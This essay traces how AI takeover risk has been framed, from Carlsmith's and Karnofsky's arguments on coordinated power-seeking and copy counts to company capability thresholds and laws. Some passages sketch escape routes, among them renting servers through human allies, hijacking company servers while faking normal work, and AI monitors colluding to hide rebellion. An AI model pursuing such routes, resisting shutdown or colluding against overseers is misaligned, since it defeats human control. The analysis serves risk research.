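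For example, a company might use one AI to check another's work for hidden sabotage. Neither could do much alone, but they might succeed together if the checker approved the sabotage. Carlsmith calls this coordinated power-seeking. If several companies' AIs went rogue without helping one another, the power-seeking would be uncoordinated. Both scenarios are harder to explain than a takeover by one AI, because several systems would have to be misaligned, and they would have to cooperate or happen to rebel at around the same time. But Carlsmith thinks these vulnerabilities will be harder to avoid than a DSA, because people will probably rely on some powerful AIs to keep others in check.

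The ability to win thus plays a larger part in 2025 than it did in the definition of an APS system, but it is now a property of the whole situation, including the AIs, safeguards and defenders. The same program could be harmless in one company and part of a global vulnerability in another.

### Whether catastrophe requires an agent

All these conditions assume that the AI is some kind of agent. Critch and Krueger's examples suggest that AI could be dangerous without being one, since machines that copy themselves without any aim could consume what people need to live. The most useful AIs may not be agents either. Eric Drexler's model of Comprehensive AI Services, which *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reviews, describes advanced AI as a collection of specialised services instead of one agent with its own goals.

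Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities an AI will need for a task, because they assume it will work as a human does. He would be substantially comforted if planners with strategic awareness turned out not to be especially useful.

But a collection of services can also be an agent. In one of his examples, four systems replace a company's chief executive. One proposes plans, one predicts their effect on long-term earnings, one predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and one divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. None of the four has the goal of increasing the company's earnings, but together they plan towards it. Dividing the work this way does, however, create places where people can inspect it.

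In response to the claim that AIs could cause a catastrophe without seeking power, Carlsmith argues that people could correct the harm more easily than if the AIs did seek power. Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it can't plan how to defeat the people cleaning it up. An AI that doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it won't try to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and contain such a problem before it threatened humanity's whole future.

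This is persuasive for faults that develop slowly and people want to fix. If software with no strategic awareness misdirects a country's food deliveries, it will not forge reports or bribe inspectors to stay in use, so engineers can replace it once they find the fault.

The reply is weaker if the harm is fast. If a government connected its nuclear missiles to a warning system that mistook a flock of birds for an attack, the error could start a nuclear war before anyone corrected it, even though the system was not trying to keep any power. Carlsmith relies on the harm being limited by the power the system already has, but that limit gives little protection if people have given it too much. An engineered virus is also a difficult case, because it has no plan but can spread faster than people respond. Carlsmith accepts that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to his worry than radioactive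 contamination is, but notes that they lack the intelligence to work against those trying to stop them.

People might also not want to correct the problem. In the earlier example of a point of no return, the government had dismissed the people who knew how to do its AI systems' work, so it could not switch the systems off without a collapse. Even if the systems did nothing to defend their position, the government's dependence on them would protect it almost as well. Later writers on "gradual disempowerment" made this kind of dependence central to their case.

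Carlsmith calls power-seeking the most salient route from unintended AI behaviour to catastrophe, but he does not claim that it is the only route to catastrophe. His estimate leaves out cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. The APS system is a good category for studying AIs that might work against humanity, but it does not cover every AI that could contribute to a catastrophe. It would omit the warning system, the tool that helped to design the virus and perhaps the systems that the government could not do without.

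## 2022: Karnofsky's argument that human-level AI could defeat everyone combined

Carlsmith's estimate depends partly on who would win if AIs sought power on a large scale. A year later, Holden Karnofsky took up a simpler form of that question on his blog, Cold Takes. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AIs no more capable than skilled people could defeat all of humanity if they worked together to do it.

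Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Subtly manipulating people or leaving them badly informed does not count. This is a much higher standard than Sotala's major strategic advantage, which an AI can have without any prospect of winning. The main difference from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is that Karnofsky asks about a whole population of AIs, whereas Bostrom asked whether one project or system could dominate the world.

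Karnofsky sets aside whether the AIs would want to do this. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity. He thinks anyone who agrees that such an attempt could succeed, and that such AI could arrive this century, should already be worried. Few things on Earth could end civilisation if they tried, so he would ask why a new one *wouldn't* be dangerous.

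That is a fair demand for evidence about motives, but it does not show how likely an attempt is. In many countries the army could overthrow the government, and people live with this because they know a good deal about what soldiers want and what restrains them. They know much less about what future AIs will want.

Karnofsky describes two ways AIs could defeat humanity. He briefly summarises the familiar one, which involves superintelligence and Bostrom's "superpowers". The other relies on there being many AIs, and he develops it because he thinks the danger remains even if AIs never become much cleverer than people.

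### One mind far better than any human

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case for the first route in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction, and at steering events towards a chosen outcome, wherever human performance can be improved on. They argue that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. Much of the book is about why its goals would conflict with human survival, but they also have to explain why people would lose that conflict.

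Bostrom had warned readers not to fixate on the details of any one takeover plan. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that one can know that a stronger player will win without knowing how. An amateur playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, cannot predict its moves, since he would otherwise play as well as it does, but he can be confident that he will lose. Their book includes a detailed story of an AI's victory, which they offer as an illustration, not a forecast.

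They also compare humanity to Aztec soldiers watching the first Spanish ships arrive. The soldiers could have made a sensible list of the weapons the strangers might carry and still left out guns, because they did not know such a weapon was possible. People today do not know everything that physics and biology allow either, so a superintelligence might win with something nobody has thought of.

The chess argument shows that failing to think of a winning plan is poor evidence that none exists, but it gives less support to the claim that one does. People trust Stockfish to win because they have seen it win many games from an equal starting position. If it gave up enough pieces at the start, it would lose to a much weaker player. In a conflict with an AI, humanity would start with nearly all the resources, including power stations, factories and armies. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need the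 further premise that the AI's advantage in skill would outweigh humanity's advantage in resources. Chess cannot establish that premise, and critics of the link between intelligence and power dispute it.

The Spanish conquest is also inconclusive as a precedent. The Spaniards had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population they were fighting, so guns alone might not have been enough. But an AI could also look for allies and use disease, so the comparison gives little reassurance.

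Karnofsky's second route requires a very large number of AIs that are willing to act together, but it does not depend on how intelligent AIs can become.

### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky imagines an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person could do remotely from a computer. Training the system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trained it could use the same computing power to run a great many copies.

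His figures are based on the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of his at Open Philanthropy, who estimated the cost of transformative AI partly by comparison with the human brain. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. The calculation is

copies running for a year = training compute / (compute per second per copy × 31.5 million seconds).

In a footnote, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running each copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, which is how he gets "several hundred million copies for about a year each".

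He writes that this is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population of about five billion.

The comparisons give a sense of scale, but an army's strength depends on its weapons and training as well as its size. Similarly, 300 million copies of one researcher would do less than 300 million times as much research, because many would have the same ideas and they would have to wait for the same experiments. The workforce comparison is more useful because the copies would begin as workers without weapons.

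Both inputs favour a high number of copies when compared with some of the report's central estimates. The computing power needed to run each copy is about a tenth of the central estimate. The training figure is about ten times the central estimate of the computing power available in 2036, when Karnofsky imagines the system arriving. He defends the choice by saying that he assumed an early arrival, and that the report's central assumptions taken together would give even more copies. A system that is harder to train arrives later and leaves more hardware available to run copies.

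The result changes a lot if the first human-level system needs less training than he assumes. As of September 2025, the largest training run in the research institute Epoch AI's published estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch has projected that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP could be possible by 2030, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Within a decade, it's conceivable that 60-80% of all jobs could be lost*.

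| Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per second per copy | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | about 317 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | about 32 million |
| 2 × 10^29 | 10^14 | about 63 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^14 | about 160,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^15 | about 16,000 |

A population of 160,000 is about the size of one large technology company. If a system trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP could do everything a remote worker can, its developer would gain a remarkable workforce, but one too small to rival humanity on numbers alone. Paradoxically, on this argument, the harder human-level AI is to build, the more dangerous it is when it first appears, because the world will have built more computers by then.

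The formula gives years of work, not the number of copies that can run at once. If training took three months, the same hardware working at the same rate could run four copies at once for each year of work the formula gives, or about 640,000 copies in the 5 × 10^26 case. Karnofsky's figure would rise to almost 1.3 billion.

In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on the Cold Takes post, one reader asked what would happen if a developer spent 99% of its budget on training and could not afford to run anything. The reply was that a developer needs about twice the training budget in total. If it could raise the first half for a speculative project, it could probably raise the second half once the project had succeeded.

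### What the AIs could buy afterwards

Karnofsky argues that the first population of AIs could grow. The AIs could earn money to buy more hardware, and they could research how to run more copies on the same chips. He thinks this could quickly lead to billions of AIs and a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

The money seems the easiest part. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so at full speed it could run ten copies, using Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, each copy costs 20 cents an hour. A copy that earned $20 an hour could pay for a hundred more. Wages would fall as large numbers of AIs entered the market, but they could fall a long way before a copy earned less than it cost to run.

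The number of chips is a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the computing capacity of all AI chips sold at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. These could run about 150 million copies at full speed, but chips rarely run at full speed when serving a model. At the 5 to 30% that Epoch assumes for OpenAI, they could run between 7.5 and 45 million. So even if AIs rented every AI chip in the world, they could not run the population that Karnofsky described without more efficient software or copies that need less computing power.

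That could change within a decade. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 2,000-fold in a little over six years, enough to go from 160,000 copies to 317 million. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that such growth can feasibly continue until 2030, although chip shortages, energy shortages or investor caution could slow it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the capacity is outside the leading AI companies, so a developer or its AIs could in principle rent some of it.

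### How many AI workers could run today

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated the number of AI workers from tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes, rather than from a comparison with the brain. It put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day.

A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output equaled that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

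Dividing OpenAI's computing power by the 10^15 FLOP per second that Epoch attributes to a brain gives only about 100,000 workers. The estimates from the two approaches differ by a factor of about 70 for the same company and chips, which is a good reason not to rely on any single figure, including Karnofsky's.

Epoch later estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which make up about 40% of the world's supply, could produce 20 billion tokens a second in reply to short requests but only 500 million in reply to very long ones. Epoch based this on Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as GPT-5. By a similar calculation, if Kimi K2.6 needs as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did, the chips could do the work of 200 million to 2 billion people on short requests and 5 million to 54 million on very long ones. The lower range is more relevant to a takeover, because AIs that carry out long projects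 have to keep a lot of earlier material in context.

How much these numbers matter also depends on how fast each AI works. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the entire world's computing power could support 6.8 million AI workers. It suggests that each might produce as much code and text as 10 to 100 people, but would be no faster than a person at clicking through ordinary desktop software. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Such a population would combine both of Karnofsky's routes, superintelligence and sheer numbers, and a headcount would badly understate how much it could do.

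Forecasters had long expected large numbers of AI systems. *Counting AGIs* quotes Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who spoke of 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6, and Aschenbrenner, who expected perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" soon after AGI arrived.

The number of agents actually at work inside one company is much smaller. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That figure covers only agents in use on one platform, so it is weak evidence of how many Anthropic could run if it stopped serving customers. None of the agents worked fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

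These agents also fall short of the workers Karnofsky imagined. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch would set for an employee. Millions of AIs that can each do part of a job are valuable to a business, but they might all get stuck on the same step of a plan to defeat humanity.

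### Bodies and off-switches

Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous even without bodies. Like Bostrom, he first suggests that they could recruit human accomplices, and he adds that they could operate robots remotely and earn money through research and trading. He asks readers to imagine a planet with a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach it only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about these people, and therefore about AIs in the same position.

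The comparison is persuasive about how much people can do over a network. But nobody on Earth could cut off the other planet's electricity, whereas Sotala had noted that AIs here would endanger themselves if they attacked while they still relied on human workers for power. Karnofsky's reply answers the claim that AIs could do nothing without bodies, but they would still have to acquire bodies before they could do without people.

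He takes the off-switch more seriously and devotes an appendix to it. If everyone realised that AIs were attacking, people could shut down or bomb the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", some property where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment. He suggests several ways to get one:

- Human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, in return for money or a promise of good treatment later.
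- AIs that found security flaws in their own company's servers could fake the appearance of normal work and use the machines for their own purposes.
- AIs that already operated drones and other weapons for an army might be able to defend a piece of territory, or make a deal with a government.

A headquarters could then buy more hardware and grow. Even if its purpose became clear, people might hesitate to attack it, much as they hesitate to attack a small country that could do serious damage in return.

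Karnofsky adds that a huge population of AIs could fit into a relatively small space, possibly underground. This is doubtful with current chips, because his own estimate of what it takes to run a copy implies that a million copies would need at least 100,000 H100s. Strange Loop Canon says the best AI chips of 2023 use 700 watts each, so the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts, about as much as a small city's homes. The power lines and the heat would be hard to hide. But a thousand copies would need only 100 chips, which would fit in an ordinary office building.

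A large population of AIs might not need to hide its data centre if the owner appeared to be an ordinary company, since companies run large data centres openly. Investigators would have to find out what the computers were doing, and for whom. Disguising the data centre therefore seems a more plausible way for the AIs to survive than hiding it, but it would require either loyal human allies or a deception that held up for a long time.

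Karnofsky thinks that allowing only a few human-level AIs to run could be more dangerous in some ways than allowing many. The unused computers would still exist, and he quotes Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped could copy itself onto hacked servers, earn money and rent more, with few other AIs competing for them. This is a strong objection to limiting how many AIs people run without changing anything else. It is weaker against controls on the chips themselves, because an owner who has to account for what each large cluster is running will notice if an escaped AI suddenly starts using one.

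### Rival AIs and warning signs

Karnofsky argues that the spread of AIs across many companies and governments won't protect people if the AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them. The contest would then be between all the AIs and all the people, regardless of who owns which AI. He grants that for many stories about new military technology, it is reasonable to object that many parties will have the technology and hold one another in check.

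This reply assumes what the objection denies. A large number of AIs helps whichever side most of them take. Suppose there are 300 million AIs. If a tenth of them rebel while the rest do their jobs, the 30 million rebels face 270 million AIs as well as humanity. If nine tenths rebel, people have only 30 million AIs on their side and cannot be sure which ones.

The objection about warning signs has a similar structure. Like Carlsmith, Karnofsky expects some warnings, but he doubts they would lead people to stop using AI. He compares the AIs to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids hopeless attacks on its government, then rises up quickly when it sees a real chance. Hundreds of AI agents joined an unauthorised attack in July 2026, and AI development continued afterwards.

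A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy replied that people can also go quickly from not fighting to fighting. Civil wars divide people with competing interests, but an AI takeover would be bad for almost everyone, which would give people an unusually strong reason to unite. The commenter did not consider this a strong objection, given humanity's record on other global problems. It also works only if people recognise the takeover, and Karnofsky's AIs would try to keep their purposes ambiguous and to have human allies.

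Large conspiracies normally have trouble keeping their secrets, but a conspiracy among copies of the same AI model might not. If each of 1,000 AIs had an independent 0.1% chance of reporting the plan to people, there would be a 37% chance that none did. With 10,000 AIs, that chance would fall below 0.01%. Copies of the same model, however, are not independent. If one copy would keep the secret in a given situation, the others probably would too, so adding more copies would hardly increase the risk of exposure.

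People would also have to notice a warning among a huge number of ordinary events. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic monitors its internal agents. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000. Another system examines activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, but only about 50 cases a week reach a person. This is far more supervision than Karnofsky's scenario mentions, and it could expose a careless rebellion early. But the monitors have to be trustworthy, because people see only what the automated systems pass on. If the monitors were AIs and part of the conspiracy, the human reviewers might never see the cases that mattered.

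### Whether the AIs would act together

Karnofsky's answers to the objections about rivalry and warning signs depend on AIs coordinating, which he assumes at the start. He says only that they would have many ways to communicate, such as opening email accounts. When a commenter asked why AIs would coordinate, he replied that the question was outside the post's scope and had no clear answer. He added that AIs developed by very similar processes might resemble one another much more than they resembled people, so he thought the chance that they would share goals, or find one another easier to work with, was "at least reasonably high".

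AIs trained in similar ways will not necessarily work toward a common goal. If every copy of a system wants the world to contain as many solar panels as possible, it does not matter to any of them which copy builds the panels. But if each copy wants *its own* production figures to be as high as possible, the copies are rivals even though they are identical. The commenter raised the related problem that, if AIs pursue their goals to extremes, even a small difference between two of them could cause cooperation to break down.

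A conflict among AIs might give people time to act, but it might also leave them as bystanders. The commenter pointed out that human wars may sometimes benefit animals without giving the animals any say in what happens to the world.

The philosopher Leonard Dung's argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 also relies on coordination. In a forum discussion of his paper, he says that a unified agent with enough power and no concern for others would plausibly try to take control. He finds the outcome hard to predict without assuming both that the agent is unified and that it has no concern for others at all.

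A critic in the same discussion objected, much as the commenter on Carlsmith's essay had, that war is usually more costly than trade and would probably not pit all humans against all AIs. On this view, even AIs that could defeat humans and cared nothing for them would have reason to make a deal.

Suppose, for example, that humans and AIs are dividing resources worth 100, that each side would lose 5 by fighting a war, whoever wins, and that both believe the AIs would have a 90% chance of winning everything. The AIs can expect 85 from a war and the humans 5. Any agreement that gives the AIs between 85 and 95 is better for both than fighting.

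Another participant replied that the two sides might not agree about the odds. If the AIs believe they have a 99% chance and people believe their own chance is 50%, the AIs will insist on at least 94 and people on at least 45. These add up to 139, so no agreement is possible. Human adversaries can learn about the odds from many past wars, but there has never been a war between humans and AIs. People would also need assurance that the AIs would not take the rest later, when the AIs were stronger. Nobody in the discussion had a good solution to this.

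Karnofsky is similarly doubtful about compromise. He accepts that AIs might deserve rights and would welcome an arrangement that respected those rights. But he expects that AIs able to defeat people entirely would run the world according to whatever goals they had.

### Failing together without a plan

AIs might turn against people at the same time without having agreed to. Karnofsky refers readers to *What failure looks like* (2019), in which Paul Christiano describes two ways people could lose control. In one, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure. A police force might reduce reported crime without making anyone safer, and a company might produce profits on paper without producing anything of value. People find it increasingly hard to change course because most of the reasoning in society is now aimed at improving these measures.

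In Christiano's other story, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence. They behave well while people are in charge because doing so gains them influence. As people hand over more work, society eventually becomes unable to recover if many automated systems fail at once. The systems then no longer benefit from behaving well. Christiano expects this kind of failure to come during a crisis such as a war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few systems fail in response to the first shock and make it worse. This puts other systems in situations unlike any in their training, and they begin to fail too.

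The systems could all fail together without communicating. Suppose 100 AIs run a country's power grids, ports and hospitals, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a particular kind of emergency. If the failures are independent, on average one system will fail, and the others can cover for it. If all 100 are copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, there is a 1% chance that they all fail at once. Testing one system would give the same failure rate in both cases.

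Correlated failure is more plausible than a worldwide conspiracy, since it requires only widespread use of similar systems and a shock that affects many of them, but it supports a weaker conclusion. AIs that stop obeying people on the same day might pursue different goals and get in one another's way, in which case Karnofsky's comparison of the number of AIs with the number of humans would not describe two opposing sides. People could still lose control without facing a united enemy if they depended on those AIs for food and electricity. Similarity also helps defenders, because once they find a flaw in one copy, they know where to look in the others.

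## 2023 to 2026: from one criterion to lists of capability thresholds

Nobody tests an AI for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) directly, because the only conclusive test would be an attempt to take over the world. A simulated attempt would have to include the armies, police forces, software companies and rival AIs that might resist. The result would depend heavily on how the programmers modelled them, and would go out of date whenever somebody secured a network or released another model. A developer needs an answer about one model within weeks, before releasing it.

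Developers and governments therefore ask whether a model can do things that a successful attack would require, such as breaking into a well-defended network or copying itself onto another company's computers. Researchers can turn these into tasks and count how often the model succeeds. The approach resembles Sotala's search for crucial capabilities, but adds thresholds.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

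The plan for such tests comes largely from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023). Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They included Kokotajlo and Christiano, who had disagreed about whether a slow takeoff could give anyone a DSA.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) proposes two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation examines whether a model could cause extreme harm. An alignment evaluation examines whether it tends to behave in ways that would lead to harm, for example by resisting shutdown, pursuing long-term goals that nobody gave it, or colluding with other AIs against people. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational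 awareness and self-proliferation.

Situational awareness here means that a model knows it is a model and can tell whether people are training, testing or using it. Self-proliferation means that a model can break out of its environment, earn money, buy cloud computing with it and run a large number of other AI systems.

Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that it is misused or misaligned. Karnofsky had similarly set motives aside. Under this rule, the office system could count as highly dangerous if it were good enough at network security, even though it has no goals of its own. The developer would then need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaves as intended. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the developer, because even when tests show that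 a model can break into a bank, no test can show that it would never try.

Shevlane and colleagues have in mind harms much smaller than world domination. Their examples include tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and political harms such as the widespread disempowerment of governments and the public. They leave out risks that depend mainly on how AI interacts with the economy and politics, because testing a model reveals little about them. Their evaluations would therefore miss the self-sustaining economy of autonomous companies that worried Critch and Krueger.

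### The thresholds of three AI companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. None of the thresholds is defined as the ability to defeat humanity, but each company has one that comes fairly close.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Autonomous replication is only a "research category", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, which means that OpenAI was still working out how it might cause harm and how to test for it. The highest level in each tracked category is "Critical". In cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), a model can reach it in either of two ways:

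- it finds unknown security flaws in many well-defended real systems and builds working attacks on them, without human help;
- it devises and carries out an entirely new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Both are abilities, so a model could meet the threshold without any tendency to attack anyone. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that Astra was the first of its models to receive the rating.

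OpenAI connects the self-improvement category with "new challenges for human control of AI systems". One way for a model to reach the Critical level in this category is to make progress between generations of models five times as fast for several months. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that about three years of progress could accumulate before anyone declared the threshold crossed. The arithmetic is right, since seven months at five times the normal speed gives 35 months of progress. The post also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generation precisely and that no outside body checks the result. It proposes halting when a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months. That would be easier to verify, although somebody would have to build and grade enough two-month tasks. It would measure general competence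 at long projects, so it is more like a threshold of general intelligence than a test of whether an AI could escape control.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, comes closer to Bostrom's question. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it defines three tiers for loss of control. At Tier 1, a model completes complex tasks less well than an expert and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. At Tier 2, it works about as well as an expert and can reliably evade many kinds of detection. At Tier 3, it is better than the best human experts at most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". One example of Tier 3 is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures".

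That example describes an AI that acts against people and succeeds, at least for a while. The threshold still concerns ability, because a model can be in Tier 3 without ever evading anyone. It also combines two standards, and the hacking system shows that an AI can meet one without the other. An AI that was very good at breaking into networks and hiding from monitors, but poor at most other work, would not fit the description of Tier 3 for loss of control. It would reach Tier 3 for cyber-offence instead, so the framework would still cover it, though more as a hacking tool than as a possible adversary. OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement.

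Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has included thresholds for "instrumental reasoning" since its version of February 2025. A model reaches the lower threshold if it has so much situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A model therefore crosses the threshold when the company lacks the evidence to rule this out, which may be well before the model could actually do it. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites the framework among company policies for testing abilities that could help an AI "undermine human control".

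Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out its capability thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry. The company's nearest equivalent is its AI R&D-4 threshold, which it defined in 2025 as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic said that once a model crosses this threshold, the company must identify the most pressing risks from "models pursuing misaligned goals" and explain how it has reduced them. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026), and it has since had to publish reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models.

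AI R&D-4 does not cover escape or conflict. The office system would probably meet it, since a junior researcher's job consists of reading, coding and running experiments. Anthropic considers dispositions only after a model reaches the threshold, when it has to argue that a model this capable will not pursue goals of its own. This order seems reasonable, but it makes crossing the threshold weak evidence of danger.

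All three companies thus define their thresholds by abilities and leave dispositions to the safeguards. OpenAI moved slightly closer to testing dispositions after the incidents of summer 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and for "safety cases", structured arguments that a model is safe enough for the next stage. The company was also preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

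### Seven capabilities relevant to loss of control

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, has a similar list. It describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The table shows the seven capabilities the report lists as relevant to loss of control, alongside the closest entries in the 2023 list.

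| Capability | What an AI with it can do | Closest entry in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Make and carry out plans, use tools, delegate work and reach goals despite obstacles | Long-horizon planning |
| Deception | Systematically create false beliefs, including about its own aims and actions | Deception |
| Theory of mind | Infer and predict what people believe, want and will conclude | Part of deception and political strategy |
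| Situational awareness | Find and use information about itself, its setting and how people could modify it | Situational awareness |
| Oversight evasion | Get around monitoring or disable it | Part of self-proliferation |
| Persuasion | Convince people to believe or do things | Persuasion and manipulation |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Create or maintain copies or variants of itself | Self-proliferation |

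Most of these abilities would help an AI avoid control, but few would help it defeat anyone. A system with all seven might be impossible to find and switch off, yet people would still control the world if it only earned money to rent its own servers. Bengio and colleagues discuss hacking and weapons elsewhere in the report, mainly as dangers from malicious users, but they mention that an AI could also use cyberattacks to deter people from regaining control.

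They add that, besides having the capabilities, an AI must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. These three conditions correspond closely to whether an AI could prevail, would try and would get the chance. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. An AI with access to cloud servers has chances to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

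In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. They also reported that experts disagree about which combination of abilities, and at what level, would be enough. A developer can therefore use the list to choose what to test, but not to decide what score should cause alarm.

### Laws that use computing power to decide who is covered

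Legislators needed a rule that companies could apply without defining intelligence, so they used training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, though the developer can contest this. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

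As of September 2025, the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which was 50 times the European threshold and 5 times the Californian one. If the hacking system took 10^24 FLOP to train, it would fall below both thresholds no matter how well it could break into networks.

For the models they cover, the laws focus on harm and control. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, treats loss of control as one of four systemic risks to assess. Its definition covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). The Code lists possible sources of this risk, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes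 in the model's goals. Arbital had discussed several of these as separate safety problems in 2017.

Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of the ways the law specifies, which include evading the control of its developer or user, and acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The threshold of 50 people is 200,000 times lower than the ten million deaths in Sotala's criterion of major strategic advantage. An AI that escaped its operator and crashed one passenger train could exceed the law's threshold without having a strategic advantage.

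Under these laws, a model's training compute, used as a proxy for general capability, determines whether the model is covered, and a criterion of harm or control determines what its developer must assess. The compute threshold is easy to administer because a company can calculate the figure before training starts and a regulator can check it without testing the model. But training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it do more computation while it answers. This extra computation can make a model much better at difficult tasks without adding to its training compute.

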